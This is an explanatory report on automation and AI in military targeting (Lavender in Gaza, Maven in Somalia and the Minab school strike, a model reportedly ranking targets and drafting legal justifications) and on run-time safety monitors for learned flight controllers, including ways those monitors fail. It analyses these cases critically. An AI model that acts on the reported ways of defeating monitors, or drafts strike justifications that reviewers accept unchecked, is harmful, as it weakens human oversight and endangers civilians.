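As with the Tornado, part of the problem was that people could not tell whether a missing reply meant that the IFF was broken. The senior RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry had recommended that every aircraft exchange a test query and reply with a control authority after takeoff. If the Gettysburg had run a similar test with a jet whose identity the crew already knew, it might have shown that the equipment was unreliable before they had to depend on it. A single test could have missed an intermittent fault, so the crew would have needed to repeat the test.

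The loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 may provide similar evidence. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake. But Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired the missiles, and that neither country had confirmed which weapon was involved. Until investigators publish their findings, it is too early to count this as a failure of automated air defence.

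### Why these inquiries give no error rate

Inquiries can reconstruct the chain of causes behind a wrong engagement in detail, but they provide little evidence of how often such chains occur. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in 2003, of which two (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Across the 41,000 coalition sorties, that is about one loss per 20,500. Neither rate gives the chance that a crew will wrongly accept a false track.

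To estimate that chance, analysts would need to know how many false tracks appeared and how many the crews rejected. A false track that a crew rejects, like a crash that automation prevents, may leave no public record. Successful engagements can also hide poor supervision. If a crew fires at a real missile without checking the classification, the engagement counts as a success, even though the same crew would have fired at a friendly aircraft misclassified as a missile.

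The 11 engagements are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample from similar wars, the true share of wrong engagements could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

Investigators also find it easier to judge whether a warning was clear enough to act on, because they already know that it was true. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

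Operational tests could provide better figures, because testers know what every track really is and can count both the errors crews catch and those they miss. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

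## Reports from war: AI-assisted target selection in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Mistakes are much harder to count in war than in operational tests. The officers who understand a targeting system usually can't discuss it, and the people who knew who was in a building may have died there. Evidence about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Somalia and Iran comes mostly from journalists' interviews with anonymous officials and from organisations that count casualties from outside. The targeting systems reportedly include software that learned from data, unlike the air-defence systems that the military inquiries examined.

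### How a recommendation shifts authority

A decision-support system leaves the formal decision with a person but changes what that person has to decide. Suppose an area contains 10,000 buildings, the software recommends 100 as targets, and an officer approves 90. The officer has considered only those 100, and the software has excluded the other 9,900 without anyone looking at them. The system also shifts the burden of proof. An analyst starting from nothing has to find evidence that a building is military, but an officer who receives a recommendation needs a reason to reject it, and that reason may not be on the screen.

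The main American example is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It draws on more than 150 data inputs, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons.

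Maven also contains Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, but accounts of its role differ. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Albergotti (2026) says in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it scans and summarises documents. If Military Times is right, the officer gets the recommendation and the argument for it from the same system. Even if Claude only summarises documents, someone who reads only the summary can't notice a warning that it leaves out. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said in an interview that he did not know whether or how the military had used the model to select targets in Iran.

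Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, says that humans will always decide what to shoot and when, and that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. But in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the line between decision support and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice", because people under time pressure approve recommendations without checking them. Both could be right, since a person may make every final decision and still catch very few errors.

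### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into an Israeli system called Lavender. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described a machine-learning program that learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

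According to these officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred people about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. It then allowed staff to use the list without examining why the program had marked each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

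An error rate of 10% would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. If the sample contained 400 people, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 2,600 to 4,800. These figures include everyone the program wrongly marked, whether or not the army attacked them.

The 10% error rate may also be too low. Whoever checked the sample had to compare Lavender's answers with something, presumably other Israeli intelligence, and any mistake the two shared would count as a correct answer. The rate also depends on the cutoff score the army used. The officers said that this threshold changed during the war, and an error rate measured at one threshold doesn't apply to another, because a lower one would include more people who resembled militants less closely.

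Five officers spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in a working week, but they would need almost four years if they spent an hour on each. The short check would also miss most of the errors the sources described. They said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name. Many people in these groups are men, so confirming the target's sex would not catch them. If a fifth of the wrongly marked people were women, the check would lower the error rate only from 10% to about 8%.

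The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. Some of this is compatible with the officers' account, since staff can use a database as a target list whatever its official purpose, and a rule that analysts examine each target doesn't show how long the examination took. The six people who chose to speak may not be typical of the officers who used Lavender. Without records of its use, outsiders can't tell how common the 20-second review was.

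Human review in Gaza has caught at least one similar error. Khlaaf describes an Associated Press investigation that found Israeli forces used language models to translate intercepted Arabic. In one case a model confused a word for "payment" with "payload", and people ended up on a target list, but someone noticed the mistake. This single case doesn't show how often human review catches such errors.

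### Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven's AI recognition software reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares civilian harm in the two years on either side of that date. Shabibi wrote the analysis for Airwars, a British group that monitors airstrikes, and the American news site The Intercept also published it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures for strikes, deaths and the share of strikes with civilian harm. The deaths per strike and the changes in the table are calculated from these figures.

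| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

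The change in the share of harmful strikes is also uncertain. About nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) were harmful in one group, and about 31 of 153 (one in five) in the other. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in four.

Policy changed in the same period. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. Before then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even if software played no part.

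The timing of the strikes suggests that policy drove the increase. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in 2017 after the designation and 47 in 2018, or about four a month in both periods. The pace had therefore risen before Maven arrived, and it hardly changed in Maven's first full year. It jumped in early 2019, when Amnesty counted 24 strikes in two months. Airwars' "before" period combines about 15 months under the strict rules with about nine under the loose ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the software.

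Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven either. Suppose it contributed to one strike in five, and the rest harmed civilians as often as before. More than 40% of the strikes that used it would have to have harmed civilians to raise the overall share of strikes that harmed civilians to one in five. That is possible, since early detections in Somalia were reportedly wrong more than half the time, but a wrong detection leads to harm only if people act on it.

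*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published by The Intercept, has a headline that suggests more than its evidence can support, but the article acknowledges other causes and says it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Its narrower claim is that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is fair, and Palantir gave no figures when it replied that its technology was critical to protecting civilians. But if AI had a modest benefit and looser rules outweighed it, the same data would not show that benefit.

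### The vehicle at Barisha

Maven's role in one strike is better documented. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to Manson's book, which Shabibi cites, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

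If Barakat's account is true, Maven did what its developers had trained it to do and detected a vehicle that people had missed. A check of its accuracy would count this as a success. But the commander needed to know whether the people inside were a threat, which a vehicle detector can't determine. The detection gave the commander one more thing to judge during a raid, with little time to find out who was in the vehicle, even though finding what people miss is usually an argument in the software's favour.

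### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The local prosecutor replaced an earlier official figure of 168 with a final toll of 156, which includes a six-month-old fetus. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, though it said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.

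The Pentagon has investigated but not published its findings, so most of what follows comes from officials who spoke anonymously. They agree that US military records still listed the site as an IRGC naval facility, which it had once been part of. Satellite images show separate entrances added between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website.

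An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote remarks about them in a digital tool. The remarks never reached commanders because the tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Other staff reviewed the same building several more times in later years, but none updated the database.

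That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes. Congress's auditors said in 2020 that it could not meet current needs, and its replacement is years behind schedule. MIDB is also the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, which makes a wrong entry especially dangerous. The entry that put the school among possible targets could also have kept it off the no-strike list. In that case, checking one list against the other would not have revealed the mistake, because both had the same source, the kind of common-cause failure that also defeats redundant computers.

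Old photographs probably don't explain the whole error. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used imagery that nobody had updated in seven years, which would date it to about 2019. The walls, entrances and football pitch were all there by then. The military's pictures may have been older or less clear than reported. It's also possible that people looking at the walled compound saw a naval facility because it was labelled as one, in which case newer pictures might not have helped much.

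### A thousand targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Officials told Bloomberg that negotiations had collapsed shortly before the war, leaving only days to assess and approve the targets, according to The New Indian Express. By comparison, intelligence staff who set out in 2017 to update several thousand old targets in North Korea took more than a year.

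Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the Minab site. Officials familiar with the investigation said confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which adding reviewers who share a record hardly reduces the chance that all of them are wrong. A lawyer asked whether an IRGC naval facility is a lawful target will correctly say yes, even if the record is wrong and the site is a school.

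Military doctrine also includes an optional process called target vetting, in which officials examine the intelligence behind a target, including new images and any disagreements about what the site is. Vetting was the step most likely to reveal the 2019 remarks, but only if the officials conducting it had searched the unconnected tool. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting before the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable", but it is unclear whether commanders ordered vetting, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

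Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have provided another check. Officials said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for this work by about 90%, and that the team at Central Command, which ran the operation, had gone from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the Minab site, and the rules didn't require such a review.

A rough calculation suggests that the cut may partly explain the lack of time to check targets. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, looking it up on public maps and searching for its name online, would take about 167 hours. Ten people working 12-hour days could finish in less than a day and a half, while one person would need two weeks. Ten minutes may be too little for a difficult site, but Reuters found this school online in Iranian business listings.

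The haste was also a choice. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from rushing under attack, particularly when a country starts the operation itself. Patriot crews had about a minute to decide because a missile might have been coming, whereas the date of the war was the only reason to decide that week about a building that had stood for years.

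### The check that staff thought Maven was making

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected it to do so. According to NDTV, a Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them.

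If these accounts are right, staff could have wrongly taken the absence of a warning as reassurance. Suppose 5% of the records behind a target list are out of date. If software detected 90% of these and gave no false alarms, a record without a flag would have only about a 0.5% chance of being out of date. If the software never checked for outdated records, the chance would still be 5%, but the screen would look the same. The volunteers who trusted a green light in the gauge experiment made a similar mistake, though their monitor did check the gauges.

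This is over-delegation in a strict sense, because staff left a check to the software when nobody had established that the software performed it. Even if Palantir is entirely right about its contract, the arrangement would still be unsafe, because each side could reasonably think the other was responsible for catching an outdated record.

After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. Hindustan Times attributes this to a source in the Bloomberg report, and nobody appears to have published a test of how well the functions work. Even a mediocre checker could be useful, because a false alarm only leads analysts to re-examine a sound record. If 20 records in 1,000 were out of date, and the software flagged 90% of them along with 10% of the sound ones, analysts would re-examine 116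 records and find 18 errors. Most of the flags would be wrong, but that is much less dangerous when people re-examine what is flagged than when they attack it. The danger would be that staff treat every unflagged record as verified, including the two outdated ones the software missed.

### Whether AI was to blame

In the weeks after the strike, several former military officials denied that AI was responsible. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence, study satellite images and build target lists over many years. They said the military uses AI mostly for unidentified or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound would have been a fixed target chosen long in advance. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human-led systems. He also argues that a closer look at the images or a simple internet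 search could have prevented the strike.

This view is persuasive about the origin of the error. People classified the site and failed to update the classification, so the record was wrong before anyone loaded it into Maven. The New Indian Express notes that the published reporting doesn't show that any AI system independently chose to attack a school.

Software that compared every target with recent images and public maps might well have found the school at Minab. The military already had powerful software in the process but apparently did not use it for this check. According to Albergotti's sources, human reviewers look over targets in the last day or two before a strike and send any with anomalies for comparison by computer vision. That comparison depends on someone noticing an anomaly first, and nobody appears to have done so at Minab.

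Albergotti's article also appeared in March, six months before Bloomberg reported that staff had relied on Maven to find bad data. The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do, because relying on software for something it doesn't do is also a human error. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, warned Albergotti that people may rely too heavily on machine outputs and skip critical review. He also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Targeting had declined as a career over two decades, he said, so by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

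Maven may have contributed most by speeding up the work. Officials said it cut some tasks from hours to minutes, and a staff that prepares more targets in the same time will pass on more errors unless its checks also improve. If the opening list had contained 100 targets, planners might have left Minab out or examined it longer, but they might also have chosen it first, since IRGC naval sites were a high priority. Nobody can say which without knowing how Maven ranked the site and what planners would have done by hand.

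The Minab case only partly supports critics who call human review nominal. Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, fits their argument closely, because reviewers had seconds to accept or reject a program's classification. At Minab, many people apparently reviewed the target and trusted a classification that other people had made. More time with the same record might not have changed their minds. They needed a second source of information and a reason to consult it.

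A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike the same day. According to NDTV, the mission said that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Its report isn't binding and didn't settle what Maven did, but the duty to verify a target is the same whether a planner or a program proposed it.

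### What outsiders can establish about secret systems

Outside casualty counts can be very good evidence of who died. At Minab, Airwars and the Iranian prosecutor reached totals within one of each other, and Airwars looked for independent sources for the names on the prosecutor's list. Official records can be far less complete. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 the US command for Africa still maintained that its operations in Somalia over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties. Airwars had documented at least 104 deaths in four years. Governments sometimes acknowledge such deaths later. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report that acknowledged this toll from attacks in Yemen in 2025, which Airwars had already documented.

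But a count of the dead doesn't show how the attacker chose the target. That information has to come from insiders, so it matters how many independent sources support each claim. NDTV, Hindustan Times and The New Indian Express all relay the same Bloomberg investigation, and the Los Angeles Times article also rests on Bloomberg's reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The claim that the target's classification was outdated has wider support, because CNN and The New York Times reported versions of it from their own sources, though some of the same officials may have spoken to more than one outlet. The claim that staff expected Maven to flag stale data appears to rest on Bloomberg alone. It is plausible and agrees with the laboratory evidence on automation bias, but officials may also find it convenient to blame a contractor's software.

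Neither kind of evidence gives an error rate. The Minab attack became known because so many children died, leaving parents behind, in a building with a name and a website. If the same kind of stale record had led to an attack on an empty warehouse, or on a house where one man lived alone, outsiders would probably never have learned that the target was wrong. The first day's 1,000 targets may have included no other such mistakes, or dozens.

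The military could answer many of these questions from its own records if Maven logs which targets it recommended, what information each reviewer opened and how long they spent on it. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Investigators submitted their report to Central Command in April. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

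In October, sources said senior Pentagon officials intended to hold the main report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It does not appear to have come out since. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials say the investigation has been all but complete for months, but the Pentagon still describes it as ongoing, and by that description the 30 days would not yet have begun.

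## Flight tests of independent safety limits

Staff preparing the strikes on Iran reportedly expected Maven to perform a check that nobody had confirmed it performed. Flight control engineers can avoid this mistake through run-time assurance, in which they build the check as a separate system, write down exactly what it covers, and ask a pilot to try to defeat it. As far as the public record shows, the monitors described here are hand-written, but some of them supervise learned software. Most of the evidence comes from test flights with a crew on board, so it is more informative about the monitors than about how an uncrewed fighter would manage without a pilot.

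### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed the standard design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. A complex controller, which can be a neural network, flies the aircraft in normal conditions. A backup controller can do very little, perhaps only level the wings and climb, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor watches the aircraft and switches to the backup before the complex controller can break a limit. Engineers therefore need strong evidence of safety only for the monitor and the backup.

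The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) shows that the monitor must consider every state the system could reach in the time the backup needs, plus two checking intervals to allow for the time between observations and the time spent calculating. If a recovery takes 3.8 seconds and the monitor checks ten times a second, it must look ahead four seconds.

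Henzinger and colleagues also explain why checking safety during operation can be easier than proving it beforehand. Suppose eight numbers describe an aircraft's state and an engineer wants to check 100 values of each. There are 100⁸ combinations, or 10 million billion. A single flight follows one path through them, and checking 100 points along that path is easy. But the monitor may discover a problem only when the aircraft is about to encounter it.

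Monitors also differ in how they intervene. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes switching systems, which replace the controller's command with a planned manoeuvre, from filtering systems, which change the command only as much as safety requires. Some systems also latch, meaning the backup keeps control until the aircraft meets set conditions. Filtering interferes less, but it leaves an untrusted controller with some influence close to the limit.

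### A floor at 300 metres

Suppose an aircraft must stay at least 300 metres above the ground. It is descending at 100 metres per second, and its backup manoeuvre is a pull-up with a net upward acceleration of 30 metres per second squared, which the pilot would feel as about 4g. The height it loses before it stops descending is

v² / 2a = 100² / (2 × 30) ≈ 167 metres

If the system takes half a second to respond, the aircraft loses another 50 metres of height, so the monitor has to intervene at about 517 metres. At 150 metres per second, it would have to intervene at 750 metres, because the height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the speed. In either case, a monitor that waited until the aircraft reached 300 metres would intervene too late.

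Suppose the altimeter reads 200 metres too high. The monitor intervenes when the reading is 517 metres, but the aircraft is really at 317. It loses 217 metres and levels off at about 100, while the altimeter reads 300. No alarm sounds, and the recording would look like a perfect test of the floor. With an error of more than 300 metres, the aircraft would hit the ground. A radar altimeter could expose the error if something compares the two readings.

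The calculation also depends on a correct model of the aircraft. If the aircraft is heavier than modelled and can pull up at only 20 metres per second squared, it loses 250 metres in the pull-up and 50 during the delay. It bottoms out at 217 metres, 83 below the floor, even if every sensor is accurate. The YFQ-42A's autopilot reportedly miscalculated the aircraft's weight, and a monitor that used the same figure could have shared the error.

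### The mathematics of Guardrails

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filtering system that applies this reasoning to several limits at once. It starts with a safety function, h, which is positive when the aircraft is within a limit and negative when it is outside. For the 300-metre floor,

h = height − 300

For several limits, the system calculates a value of h for each and uses the smallest.

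A positive h is not enough, because an aircraft at 400 metres in a steep dive is above the floor and certain to break it. Guardrails therefore repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now. It calculates

h_I = the smaller of (lowest h during the manoeuvre) and (h_b at the end)

where h_b is positive if the aircraft finishes in a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely, such as level flight. The states in which h_I is zero or more form the safe set. From any of them, the backup still works.

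The system then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The blending factor, λ, is between 0 and 1, and Singletary and colleagues calculate it as

λ = e^(−βh_I)

when h_I is positive, and set it to 1 otherwise. The constant β determines how close to the edge the aircraft gets before the backup has much influence. The table applies this to the aircraft descending at 100 metres per second, with β chosen so that the backup has half the control when h_I is 100 metres.

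| Height (metres) | h now | h_I | Backup's share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 483 | 4% |
| 800 | 500 | 283 | 14% |
| 600 | 300 | 83 | 56% |
| 517 | 217 | 0 | 100% |

If the pilot commands 1g at 600 metres and the backup commands 4g, the aircraft receives a command of about 2.7g. The pilot feels growing resistance instead of a sudden takeover, but the system starts to interfere well before it needs to.

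Singletary and colleagues prove that an aircraft starting in the safe set stays there, whatever the pilot does. The proof applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point with no wind, no sideslip and zero angle of attack. They argue that earlier work on drones and walking robots supports using such simple models, but the real F-16 still has to be tested.

### Fourteen scenarios in an F-16

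The tests took place in September 2024 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Five flights covered 14 scenarios in which Guardrails limited the aircraft's g-force, altitude, position, or some combination of these. The pilot tried to break the limits.

In one scenario, Guardrails enforced a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, which left plenty of room to recover if it failed. The pilot tried to cross both limits, but the aircraft stayed between them. In another scenario, the aircraft flew towards a geofence, a virtual boundary, and Guardrails turned it until it was flying alongside the boundary. For about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll back towards the boundary, with almost no effect, because λ was close to 1.

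In a scenario that combined limits, including a geofence and a 4g load limit, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees. The load in a level turn at bank angle φ is 1/cos φ, or about 3.9g at 75 degrees. If staying inside the geofence had required a noticeably tighter level turn, the aircraft would have exceeded the load limit. The main protection against such conflicts is to begin the turn early enough.

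Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but the measured g-force slightly exceeded its limit in several scenarios. Guardrails had limited the command, but the aircraft overshot the commanded value by a fraction of a g because its real response was more complicated than the model's. Singletary and colleagues suggest setting the command limit a little lower or using a better model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. A stronger backup would reduce this motion but take more authority from the pilot.

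In some tests, the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. Guardrails had no limit to prevent this, and the model did not account for it. An aircraft can stay above its minimum altitude and inside its geofence while becoming too slow to fly properly. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

In every one of these flights, Guardrails supervised a human pilot, although the paper's introduction presents it as a supervisor of AI as well. The mathematics doesn't depend on who or what gives the commands, and a pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test. But a neural network could send combinations of commands that no pilot would think of, perhaps changing them many times a second. Fourteen successes are also too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 19%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real flying.

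### Machine learning in the X-62A

Learned software had already flown the X-62A under different limits. In December 2022, programs from three companies and a university laboratory flew it over several days, with a safety pilot on board. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said that the team had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He considered the differences normal, and DARPA did not describe them.

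The simulations did not at first include rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Engineers added these rules before the real flights. Without them, a program could win a simulated fight with a turn that would break a real F-16, much as the AlphaDogfight winner had exploited the lack of a rule against head-on gun attacks.

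The aircraft also had protection that did not depend on correct training. The Air Current reports that an older system monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that the moments after a trip can be "disconcerting" because things seem to get worse before they improve.

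This system of safety trips dates from the late 1990s, and engineers left it alone when they upgraded the X-62A for machine learning. That was probably the most important safety decision in the programme. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The safety trips kept their service record through these changes, which left the learned programs little chance to build one.

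In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 in what Kohler describes as the first dogfights between AI and a human in real aircraft. The two planes came within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights or, according to Hefron, during the earlier flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the 21 flights took place before the dogfights, whereas Kohler appears to count the dogfights among the 21.

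Whichever count is right, 21 flights without a human takeover are compatible with a true takeover rate as high as about one in every seven or eight flights. These accounts also omit how often the automatic trips activated. If the trips had caught many errors before the pilots needed to act, the lack of human takeovers would be good evidence that the trips work but much weaker evidence that the AI is reliable.

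The software has continued to change quickly. In 2025 students at the school flew programs that had learned to evade missiles. Aerospace America describes a flight in which the AI banked and dived the aircraft while neither person on board was in control. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* says that the company's engineers could recreate the AI's behaviour in simulation, then develop and test corrections within hours. Changing the software this quickly is much easier to justify when an independent system limits what a bad correction can do.

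Aircraft like the X-62A usually fly with simulated sensor data, as New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains. In April 2026, the X-62A's AI used an infrared sensor to follow a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) claims 27 intercepts in eight flights. This test is more realistic, but the AI could follow the wrong aircraft without breaking any of the 200 limits if it flew smoothly and kept a safe distance.

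Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a separate test that month of "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that users set. The Air Force does not appear to have published how well the rules worked. The result matters for uncrewed fighters because a safety trip on the X-62A gives control to a pilot in the cockpit. An uncrewed aircraft needs a backup that can keep flying by itself, or at least until someone on the ground can take over through a radio link that may be slow or jammed.

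### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Air Force has gone beyond flight tests with one protective system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which it began fitting to its F-16s in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Singletary and colleagues describe flying into the ground as the leading cause of F-16 deaths. In many such accidents, the aircraft is working properly, but the pilot is disoriented or has passed out from high g-forces.

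In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and Auto GCAS pulled his F-16 out of the resulting dive. A warning would not have helped him, which is the main argument for giving a protective system the authority to act. The collision-avoidance system on most airliners only recommends a manoeuvre, which the pilot must then fly.

Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, cited the F-16's collision avoidance system as a basis for the X-62A work. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 system has saved "a number of lives". These rescues are stronger evidence than a planned test because the emergencies were unplanned. A full assessment would also need the system's flight hours, the crashes it failed to prevent, and the times it pulled up unnecessarily.

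A protective system can do harm when it intervenes unnecessarily. MCAS was also a protective function, and it flew two airliners into dives. Like automation in general, such a system can prevent far more crashes than it causes and still cause many of those that remain.

Hobbs and colleagues quote a design rule for Auto GCAS that the recovery must not harm the pilot, the aircraft or its components. A late, decisive intervention helps meet this rule because it avoids interrupting the pilot during ordinary low flying. Blending, as in Guardrails, begins earlier and more gently. Which approach is right depends partly on how often the aircraft has good reason to fly near the limit.

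### Looking for unsafe interactions

A protective layer can pass its own tests and still interact badly with the rest of the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues looked for such problems with Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In STPA, engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of who or what can give each command and what information comes back. For every command, they work out how it could be unsafe and what might cause that, then write requirements to prevent it.

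STPA considers a command unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to the pull-up from the earlier example.

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The aircraft pulls up into another aircraft just above it |
| Not given when needed | The altimeter reads too high |
| Too early or too late | The monitor underestimates the aircraft's weight and waits too long |
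| Too short or too long | The aircraft keeps climbing until it loses too much speed |

In the first example, no part has to be faulty, because the monitor may have no information about the other aircraft. A fault tree that includes only component failures could miss this. Asking the same questions might have exposed the danger in the 2003 Patriot shootdown, in which ordering a launcher to "ready" while the battery was in automatic mode caused it to fire.

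Hobbs and colleagues applied the method to a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly a jet into formation beside a crewed aircraft. A run-time monitor would prevent collisions and keep the jet inside the test range. A second monitor would watch limits on variables such as speed and angle of attack, and a safety pilot would supervise everything. They listed six hazards and five kinds of loss, including injury and mission failure.

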